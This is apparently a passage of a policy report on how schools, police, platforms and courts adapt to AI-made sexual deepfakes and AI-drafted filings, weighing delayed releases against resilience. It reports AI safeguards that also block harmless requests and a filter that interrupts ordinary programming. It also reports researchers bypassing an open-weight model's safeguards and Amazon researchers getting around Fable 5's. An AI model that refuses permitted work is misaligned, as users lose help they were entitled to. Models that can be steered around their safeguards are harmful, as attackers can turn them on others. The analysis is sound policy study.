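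The Act requires public-school principals, in the first five days of each school year, to tell every pupil from sixth grade up about the offences. Parents must sign a form to confirm that they have understood. This could deter some pupils, but the Act does not set out what a counsellor should do when three girls arrive at 7 a.m. with a rumour. A school could follow it exactly and still repeat most of what happened at Sixth Ward. A separate law, summarised in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 496 (SB 346)* (2026), bans students and school staff from using deepfakes to harass a student and lets the state education board write rules to carry out the ban. Those rules could fill the gap if they cover how schools handle reports as well as punishment.

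The possession offence may even discourage witnesses. The photograph from the bus, which supported the girl's account, reportedly showed fake nudes of her friends on the boy's phone. The Act protects people who receive such an image unintentionally, but photographing a screen is deliberate. A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge a pupil gathering evidence for a teacher, but a cautious pupil might still not take the picture. Schools could reduce that risk by telling pupils to report what they see and leave the evidence to the police.

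The girl's family wanted the law to go further. "The software companies need to be held liable for what they're doing," their lawyer says in Curtis (2026), *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images*. Legislators took one step in that direction with Act 211, which Phelps Dunbar reports bans using a child's image to train a model to produce child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to developers who build a model for that purpose, but probably not to those whose general image editor turns out to be capable of undressing people in photos.

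### Are lawsuits reaching the toolmakers?

Government lawyers have had some success against nudify sites. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of them in August 2024. By June 2025, according to Chiu's office, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. The lawsuit made these sites harder to reach, but that doesn't show how many users stopped making fake nudes and how many moved to another site.

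Individual victims have more trouble finding the company. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the maker of ClothOff, an app that a classmate had allegedly used on a photograph of her when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and three months later her lawyers were still trying to serve it with the court papers. The families suing Lancaster Country Day School also named ten AI companies, but only as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10". By late November 2026, about five months after the case began, police had long since identified the two boys, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), an amended complaint still did not identify the companies.

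This helps explain why schools are such common defendants. A school has a known address, written policies that a lawyer can compare with what staff did, and usually insurance. It can face a claim even if it reports an incident promptly. In ABC7's *School district facing legal action over alleged nude photos incident*, a California superintendent says the district reported the allegations to the sheriff immediately. The pupil who made the image is easy to find but seldom has money. California law allows up to $150,000 in damages against someone who acted with malice, but PetaPixel's *California School District Faces Lawsuit After Student Shares AI Nude Photos* (2025) found it unclear whether anyone had ever received such damages. The number of lawsuits against schools is therefore a poor measure of how much of the harm schools cause.

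Large AI developers are easier to find, and victims have sued xAI over Grok. Section 230 may protect an AI developer less than it protects a platform, because the developer's own software makes the image. Minnesota has banned nudification tools outright. *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps* (Sunil, 2026) reports that victims there can sue the provider and that a court rejected xAI's attempt to block the law. That early ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional, and xAI's challenge was still going on in August. By early December 2026 there was no sign that a US court had ordered an app maker or AI developer to pay damages to a pupil over a deepfake.

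### Does blaming toolmakers excuse the boys?

Critics of these suits can point out that a pupil chose a classmate's photograph, asked for a fake nude and showed it to friends, and that most minors know this is illegal. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended the related principle that when someone freely and deliberately does harm, we normally treat that person as the cause, not whoever supplied the means. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not responsible for a stabbing. If lawyers and reporters talk mainly about the app, boys may conclude that the app is to blame.

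A court can punish a boy in full and also make the app company pay, though, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. Schools also tend to punish severely once they know who made an image, so there is little sign so far that criticism of AI companies has made schools lenient. The objection is stronger when a court divides damages. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, if a jury awards $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the app company, the boy or his parents owe $40,000. Legislators who dislike that result could make each defendant liable for the whole amount.

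The knife comparison is also weak for an app whose main purpose is to undress people without their consent. Its maker expects customers to do what the boy did and charges them for it. The comparison is much better for a general image editor, which millions of people use harmlessly. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) raises a related concern about the Minnesota law, that a ban broad enough to cover every nudify tool may also cover edits people make to pictures of themselves.

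A fair rule for general tools would depend on what the company knew and could have done. A developer whose image editor produced a few abusive images before anyone had reported the problem has a reasonable defence. That defence weakens with every week that the company knows about the abuse and could block it but leaves the feature running.

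## How long does adaptation take, and what shortens it?

A fair judgment of an institution's response depends partly on how long it has had to prepare. The table covers sexual deepfakes for schools, police and platforms, and AI-drafted filings for courts. It gives the earliest clearly dated event at each stage, with the months since the first known cases in brackets. Open-ended counts run to December 2026.

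| | Schools | Police | Platforms | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known cases | mid-2023 | mid-2023 | December 2017 | March 2023 |
| First formal rule | June 2024, one New Jersey district (11) | Older federal ban on altered sexual images of real children (0) | February 2018, Reddit (2) | May 2023, one Texas judge (3) |
| Wider rule in force | July 2026, Illinois (36) | May 2025, federal ban on publishing intimate deepfakes (22) | May 2026, 48-hour removal duty (101) | No national rule (45 so far) |
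| Most staff trained | No (41 so far) | No sign of it (41 so far) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Routine, adequate response | No (41 so far) | No (41 so far) | Unproven (108 so far) | Partly, in federal courts |

Platforms look slowest because their count starts in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted face-swapped pornography of actresses. Reddit banned such material within about two months. If the count started in mid-2023 instead, the time until the law required platforms to remove such material would be 34 months, close to the 36 months for schools in Illinois. A platform's own rule is also weak evidence of adaptation, since X already banned sexual deepfakes when it ignored 25 reports of them in 2024.

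The New Jersey district is Westfield, where fake nudes of several girls circulated at the high school in October 2023. According to *Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI 'Deepfakes'* (Banerji, 2024), the mother of one girl urged the district that year to add deepfakes to its policies. The district amended its code of conduct eight months after the images appeared, and its board adopted a policy on AI use four months later. Another district may have acted sooner but received no press coverage.

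Illinois's deadline of 1 July 2026 is firm, but it marks a change in written rules only. Schools had a year to prepare after the bill passed. *Illinois schools grapple with AI cyberbullying, deepfakes as new law takes effect* (Taxay, 2026) reported that the state's education board, which had to produce guidance by the same day, was still working on it when the rule took effect. In *How One State’s Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* (Banerji, 2026), one principal said her school had left its policy unchanged because the word "cyberbullying" already covered the new offence. She may be right, but the unchanged policy gives teachers no new information about fake nudes.

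In March 2023, a New York lawyer's filing in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases that a chatbot had invented. People had probably filed chatbot drafts before then without anyone noticing. Texas judge Brantley Starr ordered lawyers to certify that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. That rule deals with invented citations, but courts have no comparable rule for the growing number of lawsuits. Federal courts are a partial success because they were still closing cases at their usual speed in mid-2025.

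For police, the law was rarely the slowest part of adapting. Louisiana banned the malicious spread of AI-made nudes in 2024, but the charges over the Lafourche Parish images in September 2025 were believed to be the first under that law, according to the Associated Press story on PBS.

### What sets the pace

Legislatures work to fixed calendars. The fight on the Louisiana school bus happened in August 2025, after that year's regular session had ended, and legislators were debating bills in response by March 2026, as Curtis reported. Federal court rules follow an even stricter calendar. When the evidence committee held back its deepfake rule in May 2026, it delayed the earliest possible start date by a year.

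A legislature may also need several attempts, because each law tends to address the concerns of whoever asked for it. PublicSource reports that the Pennsylvania District Attorneys Association prompted two laws on AI-made images, in 2024 and 2025. The first banned AI depictions of child sexual abuse, and the second banned deepfakes meant to mislead or harm. Neither dealt with schools that fail to report, a problem the Lancaster case had also exposed. The third law does, and it should take effect in late January 2027, about 38 months after the first tip. Prosecutors had an organisation to ask for the powers they needed, but pupils who might need a teacher to report something had no comparable group.

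Budget cycles add to the delay. An agency that misses one budget usually has to wait for the next before it can advertise a job, and hiring then takes months, as it did at Oregon's child-abuse task force.

Schools do much of their staff training just before the school year, so a rule that takes effect in July can reach teachers within weeks. If it takes effect in January, as in Pennsylvania, teachers may not hear about it until August unless schools arrange a special session. Training on AI-enabled harms also competes with other topics for time. *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* (Langreo, 2025) reports that half of teachers had attended at least one session on using AI in their work by autumn 2025. A teacher could learn to plan lessons with a chatbot at such a session without learning whom to tell about a fake nude.

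The longest delay comes from waiting for a local incident. Several people told Pfefferkorn's team that schools often teach about online exploitation only after something has happened. Taxay reports that Lake Zurich High School in Illinois, for example, began a series of education efforts for students and families in 2026, after pupils made sexual images of classmates and the school went to the police.

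Schools that prepare only after their first case will adapt slowly, because cases are rare. If 8% of schools learn of a case each year, as the teacher surveys suggest, about 22% would be ready after three years, and it would take more than eight years to reach half. In each of those schools, pupils would have been harmed before the school prepared.

### How payment cards became harder to copy

Payment-card fraud is an older harm that institutions have partly adapted to. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copied data useless in a shop that reads chips. French banks had moved their cards to chips by the early 1990s, but American shops were still swiping stripes two decades later.

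Since the early 1970s, US federal law has limited a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, so banks and shops bore most of the cost of fraud. This gave banks a reason to upgrade, but banks issue the cards and shops own the terminals, so neither gained much by upgrading alone.

The card networks solved this with a "liability shift". If a thief used a counterfeit card in a shop, whichever side had not upgraded paid for the loss. Britain introduced the rule in January 2005. The payments industry reported that losses from card fraud in British shops fell by about half between 2004 and 2008. In the United States, Visa announced its version in August 2011 and applied it to most shops in October 2015, 50 months later. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers fell by about three-quarters within roughly three years.

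Fraudsters partly adapted by shifting to purchases made online, by telephone or by post, where the chip offers no protection because nobody inserts the card. In Britain, losses from this kind of fraud about doubled between 2004 and 2008, though some of the rise reflects the growth of online shopping.

Banks bore the losses from magnetic-stripe card fraud, yet tolerated it for decades. Progress came when the losses fell on the particular company that was holding up the change and could afford to make it. A pupil shown in a fake nude bears most of the harm but can't change the app, the platform or the school. Fines under the Take It Down Act shift some of the cost to platforms, but no comparable rule makes an unprepared school pay, because Title IX damages require conduct far worse than slowness.

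Banks also had better information. Every fraud left a loss that somebody had to write off, so banks could see within months whether chips were reducing fraud. Schools have no routine count of deepfake cases, so a district can't easily tell whether its policy works.

Forty-one months seems slow for schools, even compared with 50 months for the card companies, which had to replace hundreds of millions of cards and millions of terminals. A school mostly needs a named person, a short procedure and an hour of staff time.

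### What has shortened the lag

Dedicated money has the best evidence behind it. Oregon's new analysts nearly eliminated the wait for someone to review a tip. The evidence from schools is weaker. In *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 American principals between December 2025 and February 2026 and scored each school on how far it had organised its use of AI through policies, training and tools. Schools that had spent federal pandemic relief funds on AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than similar schools. Overall spending per pupil made little difference. The funds may not have caused the higher scores, because a principal who is keen on AI might both find the money and write the policy.

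Model policies save drafting time, but nobody seems to have tested whether they improve the response to a real case. The Center for Democracy & Technology offers one to districts. Opportunity Labs worked with teachers, lawyers and the parents of victims on another, which shows schools how to amend their existing rules, according to Government Technology. Massachusetts announced statewide guidance in April 2026, 33 months after the first school cases, according to *Governor Healey Provides Guidance to Schools to Investigate Deepfake Images and Videos* (Massachusetts Governor's Office, 2026).

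Optional guidance mainly helps schools that look for it. In *AI Early Adopters*, Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues (2026) found that most of the state education agencies they studied were reluctant to impose requirements, partly because many doubted they had the authority to impose them or the staff to enforce them. Ohio, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 requiring the state to write a model AI policy and every district to adopt it or write its own. That should greatly shorten the gap between the first schools to have a policy and the last, although a general AI policy may still include little about fake nudes.

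Central expert units help because individual schools see too few cases to gain experience. If 8% of schools have a known case each year, a state team advising 1,000 schools would see about 80 a year and could become good at handling them. It could tell a head teacher on the first morning whom to call and what not to search.

A central unit can also become a bottleneck. In 2024, Stanford researchers warned that NCMEC, which receives all American tips, lacked the resources to handle a surge of AI-generated material, according to NCJA. NCMEC's technology was outdated, and many of the tips it received were incomplete or inaccurate.

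Shared image lists save time on the many duplicates in companies' reports and spare people from having to view them again, but they don't help with the first copy of a new fake.

### Can AI tools supply the missing hours?

Optimists argue that AI will strengthen defenders as quickly as it strengthens abusers, since the advances that let a pupil make a fake nude also let a detective sort a seized hard drive. *The fight against child sexual abuse*, an article in a police science magazine, describes two tools that British police have tried. One sorts images by severity before an officer grades them, and police hoped it would raise the grading rate from at most 200 images an hour to 2,000. The other examines devices at the scene and could process a one-terabyte drive in as little as 30 minutes, a task that can take 24 hours.

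These figures are projections, and the article gives no error rates. Suppose a drive holds 100,000 images, of which 100 show abuse, and a tool finds 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. An officer would have to grade about 1,100 images instead of 100,000, which takes five and a half hours at the old rate instead of 500. But the tool would miss five abuse images, and one of them might be the only picture of an unidentified child. Police could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the images the tool didn't flag, though this would use up some of the time saved.

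AI legal research tools have given false answers often enough in testing that courts have reason not to use them without supervision. No error rates seem to be public for tools that sort court cases, such as the one in the Texas project.

Even an accurate tool speeds up only part of a case, and it doesn't shorten an interview with a frightened child. Suppose sorting images takes up a quarter of a 40-hour investigation and a tool removes 90% of that work. The investigation then takes 31 hours, and a team that could clear 100 cases a month can clear about 129. If 110 cases arrive each month, the backlog stops growing. But if arrivals then rise by 11% a year, the recent rate in Georgia, they will pass 129 in about 18 months. To keep up, the police need the tool to keep improving or have to find another one.

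The best-tested tool in the police article tries to prevent offences instead, and it takes up no detectives' time. When adults searched Pornhub's British site for child abuse material, they saw a warning and a chatbot that offered confidential help. Between March 2022 and August 2023 the site displayed the chatbot 2.8 million times, and users made 1,656 requests for information or support, about one for every 1,700 displays. Searches for such material fell by a statistically significant amount, and most sessions that triggered one warning appeared to contain no further such searches. Some people may have moved to other sites, so the fall in searches on Pornhub could overstate the fall in offending.

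The optimistic claim depends not only on capability but also on institutions adopting tools as fast as offenders do. Campos and Singleton's survey shows why they often don't. The share of principals who said their teachers used AI rose from 6% in June 2022 to 90% in June 2025. By then about 64% of schools had provided any training on it, and the following winter 58% still had no written policy. In Campos and Singleton's simple economic model, the difference arises because a teacher can draft a lesson plan with a chatbot without anyone's help and benefit immediately. Training, policies and shared tools take staff time, so a school invests in them only where it expects the extra benefit to justify the extra time.

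Like the teacher with the lesson plan, a pupil with a nudify app can use it at once, without a committee's approval. Before police or courts can use a tool that sorts evidence or filings, they need a contract, a security check, trained staff and somebody who answers for its mistakes. AI may well give them a great deal of extra capacity over time, but the evidence so far suggests that this capacity arrives later than the harm, mostly because of the institutions rather than the technology.

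### Who gets the help first

Some institutions will take much longer to adapt than others. RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 3,631 public-school principals about the 2023–24 school year. It found that 13% of principals in the highest-poverty schools said their school or district had provided guidance on AI, compared with 25% in the lowest-poverty schools (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*).

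Later figures cover training instead of guidance. In autumn 2024, 39% of high-poverty districts and 67% of low-poverty districts trained teachers on AI, according to K-12 Dive. RAND projected from districts' plans that about six in ten high-poverty districts and nearly all low-poverty districts would have done so by autumn 2025, Education Week reported. Dusseault and colleagues give 62% and 87%, which look like the same projection rather than a new count. If districts followed their plans, the high-poverty rate rose from 58% of the low-poverty rate to 71%, but the gap narrowed only from 28 percentage points to 25. A Gallup survey in early 2026 found that teachers in higher-needs schools were still less likely to receive guidance, according to K-12 Dive.

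Campos and Singleton found a smaller difference on their broader measure. A public school one standard deviation more disadvantaged than average scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower, which would put an otherwise average school at about the 46th or 47th percentile. Private schools trailed ordinary public schools by much more, about 0.4 standard deviations. Lancaster Country Day is a private school, but one case isn't enough to conclude that private schools handle deepfakes worse.

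None of these surveys covered fake nudes. A poor school with an experienced counsellor could handle a case better than a rich one whose teachers have all learned to write prompts. The figures are better evidence of who will be able to buy AI tools and run them safely.

District size accounted for about 36% of the difference between richer and poorer public schools, and adding spending per pupil explained little more. A large district can pay one specialist to write a policy, test a product and train staff in 50 schools, while in a small district a principal may have to do the same work alongside other duties.

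Small institutions could therefore gain more from sharing a specialist than from a modest grant each. Utah negotiates prices for AI tools statewide, checks their privacy terms centrally and has trained more than 6,500 educators, according to Dusseault and colleagues. British police already share a national image database, which gives a small rural force the same list of known images as London's.

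## Is slow adaptation a reason to slow or stage AI releases?

If institutions need years to prepare for a new harm, the company whose technology makes the harm possible could wait for them. A developer can hold a model back entirely or stage its release, giving it to a few trusted users before the public. Either choice creates a head start, which is the time between a capability first existing in restricted hands and its becoming widely available. The argument for slowing or staging releases has five premises:

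1. Some capabilities cause harm soon after release.
2. Institutions need time to prepare for that harm.
3. Holding back a release gives them time.
4. They would use the time to prepare.
5. The harm this avoids outweighs the cost of waiting.

Schools and police clearly need time, since neither is ready for AI-made sexual images after more than three years. But harm doesn't always follow a release quickly. Grok users made sexualised pictures of real people within weeks of getting an image editor, while the self-represented share of federal lawsuits began to rise only about a year after ChatGPT came out, so courts had that year to prepare without OpenAI delaying the release.

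Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for the most advanced systems because it gives society more time to adapt, but they don't expect time alone to be enough. They point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that institutions may lack the money or skills to act on a known risk.

### How long can a developer hold a capability back?

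A developer that waits delays only its own model, and rivals catch up as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this trend. Better chips and training methods raise "compute efficiency", the performance a developer gets for a given amount spent on training compute. More developers can then afford any given level of performance (the access effect), while the richest reach higher levels on the same budget (the performance effect). Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large developers and then spread to others.

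Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of reaching a given capability about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million two years later. Costs for other kinds of AI may fall at different rates, but they are falling too.

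In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. Toner argues that governments can't extend the buffer forever. Regulators can watch the few companies that can afford to build the most advanced models, but an ability such as hacking a power grid stays just as dangerous as it gets cheaper, so restricting it would require watching more and more people. Toner therefore opposes indefinite restriction but supports short delays that defenders use to prepare.

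Staged releases can no longer give institutions time to prepare for fake nudes, because models that can make them are already public. In April 2022, OpenAI gave only selected users access to its image generator DALL-E 2. That August, Stability AI published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it and remove its safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues note that by 2024 people had used such open-weight models to make sexual deepfakes and CSAM. People who build nudify apps on these models don't need access to the ones that more cautious developers restrict.

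Developers of closed models have a slightly longer lead over open-weight models in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index kept by the research group Epoch AI and finds that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A delay by one company can therefore give institutions months to adapt, but schools have already taken years.

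### What a head start buys

A simple model shows how much those months are worth. A capability first becomes available to a restricted group at month 0 and is widely released at month T. An institution that starts preparing at month s and needs L months is ready at month s + L, so it is unprotected for max(0, s + L − T) months after wide release.

| Situation | T | s | L | Months unprotected after release |
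|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head start | 0 | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| One-year head start | 12 | 3 | 24 | 15 |
| One-year head start, and preparation begins six months early because of a forecast | 12 | −6 | 24 | 6 |
| Four-month head start, used only to name a contact person and brief staff | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If an institution starts preparing early, each month that release is delayed shortens its unprotected period by a month, until that period is gone. Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, which raises T in the model, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, which lowers s.

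If a school starts preparing only after its own first case, k months after release, then s = T + k, and the unprotected period is T + k + L − T, or k + L. Delaying release doesn't shorten this period. If k is 12 and L is 24, the school is unprotected for 36 months whether the developer waited a day or two years. Delay still postpones the first cases, which spares some pupils who would have been victims in the meantime, but it postpones the technology's benefits by just as long.

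Face-swapped pornography appeared more than five years before the first widely reported school cases, and few schools acted on the warning. But early fakes took some skill to make, so head teachers had little reason to expect them from 14-year-olds.

Suppose that 5% of a state's 1,000 schools prepare when they hear a warning and the rest wait for a case. Delaying an AI release by one more month would then mean that 50 schools each spend one month less unprotected. If 8% of schools have a known case each year, as the teacher surveys suggest, about a third of one case would occur at a prepared school instead of an unprepared one. If a law made all 1,000 schools start preparing on the same early date, the extra month would raise that number to about seven cases.

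The model treats an institution as unprotected until it is fully ready, but in practice partial preparation gives some protection. A school that names a contact person in the first week has already fixed one of the most common failures. Estimates of L are also guesses until somebody measures how well institutions can respond. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure a society's resilience to foreseeable shocks.

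### A real head start: Project Glasswing

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

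Outside tests support the claim that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch is less sure that the model was ahead in finding flaws, since earlier models were already good at that. Of Mythos Preview's five reports on curl, a heavily checked code library, only one identified a real security flaw, and it was minor.

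Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 blocked risky hacking requests. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

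The head start on the dangerous capability itself lasted longer. It ended when the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete exploits without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Epoch AI's index also ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The US government published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the head start lasted at most about five and a half months from the April announcement. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview privately for some time before the announcement.

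The partners made good use of those months. In the first few weeks, they found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, struggled more. By 22 May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Across flaws of every severity, about 6% had been fixed by that date, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

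In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's records on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. In nearly five months, Anthropic had reported to maintainers about 2,500 of the 26,153 possible flaws it had counted. Its public ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, so maintainers had fixed between 8% and 17% of the reported flaws. At that pace, Anthropic would need nearly four more years to report the rest.

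Many of the remaining flaws may not matter much. Among the flaws in the ledger scored by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 92% serious or critical, but the maintainers agreed on only 51%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects that outsiders can't check the results because Anthropic has released too few details. But even Anthropic's own figures show that the model found flaws much faster than people could confirm and fix them.

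Nobody knows how many attacks the programme prevented, because there is no comparable period without it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The number that defenders need to fix urgently had grown much less. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsiders an earlier view of open models after a rush of critical flaws in October. Reports of strain on emergency teams seemed to Lambert "like the system working", because they showed people trying to fix the problem.

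### Who can use the time?

Software maintainers could still do more with a head start than a school district could. A good bug report shows the maintainer which code is faulty, and sometimes how an attacker could exploit it. The maintainer can then change the code, test the fix and send it to every user, protecting each device that installs it. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website.

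A school district with early access to an image generator would have nothing comparable to fix. It can't change nudify apps, and its new policy doesn't protect neighboring districts. The district may also wait years for a case that shows whether the policy works.

A more advanced image generator offers little defence against fake images. Pilz and colleagues point out that some uses of AI have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. Once a fake nude is convincing enough to humiliate someone, a better generator can't undo the harm. In hacking, by contrast, defenders with an advanced model can find flaws before criminals with weaker models do.

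School districts benefit from vendors' software fixes only once they install them. Lichtenberg reports that the median time from the publication of a flaw to its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A district that updates its servers only every summer would often be too late. But hasty updates are also risky. Microsoft traced an outage of nearly 24 hours in November 2026 to a bug in an update from July.

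Early access to better tools for sorting images could help police, but they would still need more staff. If the head start is shorter than the budget cycle, it will end before a police force can hire them.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to limit harm wherever it comes from. One reason they give is that harmful and harmless requests to a model often look the same. A marketer and a fraudster might both ask for a persuasive email, for example. An email filter or a browser warning can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would require harsher controls as training gets cheaper, and would leave everyone exposed if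 one of those models leaked.

The email argument applies well to AI-drafted lawsuits, because a developer can't tell which of two complaints describes a real injury. It applies poorly to fake nudes, since a developer can refuse every request to undress someone in a photograph and lose little of value. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, likewise notes that the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

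The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI was dangerous enough to justify unusual government limits on what companies release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, says publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced AI. It concludes that governments should focus on preparing for wide access, and calls Glasswing important but insufficient because schools, hospitals and small agencies remain poorly defended.

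Slow adaptation is a problem for this position too. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have invested little in resilience, partly because it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many organizations. A delay requires a few companies to agree, whereas preparing schools means changing practice in about 13,000 districts. Their best reply is that someone has to do this work anyway, because a delay stops protecting people once the capability has spread.

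The dispute over whether AI is "normal" doesn't settle whether to delay releases. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects the comparison with earlier inventions but suggests that some of the policy conclusions drawn from it may be right. It warns against slowing defensive AI while adversaries improve their attacks.

These positions are closer than they sound. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Toner wants large public projects to strengthen defences, and admits that a buffer may be too short or the necessary changes may be too hard. They all agree that governments should not count on keeping a dangerous capability scarce for long.

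### When is a delay worth its cost?

Delaying wide release also withholds useful tools, including defensive ones. Organisations outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to check their own systems, although the programme later added about 150 members in more than 15 countries. The model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. In three weeks, businesses used a weaker Claude model that was already on sale to fix more than 2,100 flaws. They were mostly repairing their own code, which is faster than persuading a volunteer to repair it. Delaying ChatGPT would have kept drafting help from people with good legal claims as well as those with hopeless ones.

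A developer can reduce this drawback by restricting one function instead of the whole model. In June, Anthropic made most of Fable 5's abilities available to the public but sent risky hacking requests to a weaker model. The safeguards also stopped some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added a filter after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. The filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming more often.

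Slow adaptation is therefore a good reason for a short delay when no one else offers the capability yet and particular defenders have work they can do in the meantime. Glasswing met both conditions, at least for writing exploits, but a general pause on image generators to help schools would meet neither. Schools would gain more from a legal deadline for naming a contact person and briefing staff, which could take effect within a few months.

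Even though nudify apps already existed, xAI should have held back Grok's image editor until Grok reliably refused to undress people. This would have been a different kind of delay, because its length would have depended on xAI's engineers rather than on how long schools or police needed to prepare. Many of the abusive requests were so blunt that even basic testing before release should have exposed the problem.

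## Can AI rules rely on enforcement after the harm?

Upstream controls restrict a developer, model, app or distributor before anyone misuses the technology. A law that forced xAI to fix Grok's image editor before releasing it would be an example. Most laws on AI-enabled harm instead rely on downstream enforcement. They let companies build and sell the tool, and leave police, courts and platforms to detect, remove or punish misuse after it happens.

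### The case for punishing misuse

Enforcement after the harm targets wrongdoing and leaves lawful uses alone. A prosecutor can charge a boy who makes a fake nude without affecting anyone who uses the same image editor on holiday photographs. Legislators also don't have to predict which tools will cause trouble. When AI image generators appeared, US federal law already banned sexual images made by altering photographs of real children, so it covered the AI versions from the start. Legislators in 2015 would probably not have foreseen chatbots inventing citations that ended up in court filings, but in 2023 judges could use much older rules to punish the lawyers responsible.

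Enforcement after the harm works only if someone notices the harm and reports it. The authorities then have to identify the person responsible, act in time to limit the damage, and punish offenders often enough to deter others. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of these five steps succeeds 60% of the time. Then about 8% of cases (0.6⁵) get through all five. Raising one step to 90% increases that to about 12%. For half of all cases to get through all five steps, each step would have to succeed about 87% of the time.

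The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with a 90% chance at each step, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average chance per step is still 60%, but about 30% of cases now get through every step. Nearly all of those are easy ones, such as a pupil who shows a picture to friends who know his name, while an anonymous stranger would still face almost no risk.

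Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Longer sentences are therefore a poor substitute for catching more offenders, especially when many offenders are 14 years old.

### Where cases drop out

Many victims don't know that an image exists. In late September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites that host sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or candid images of women. They linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

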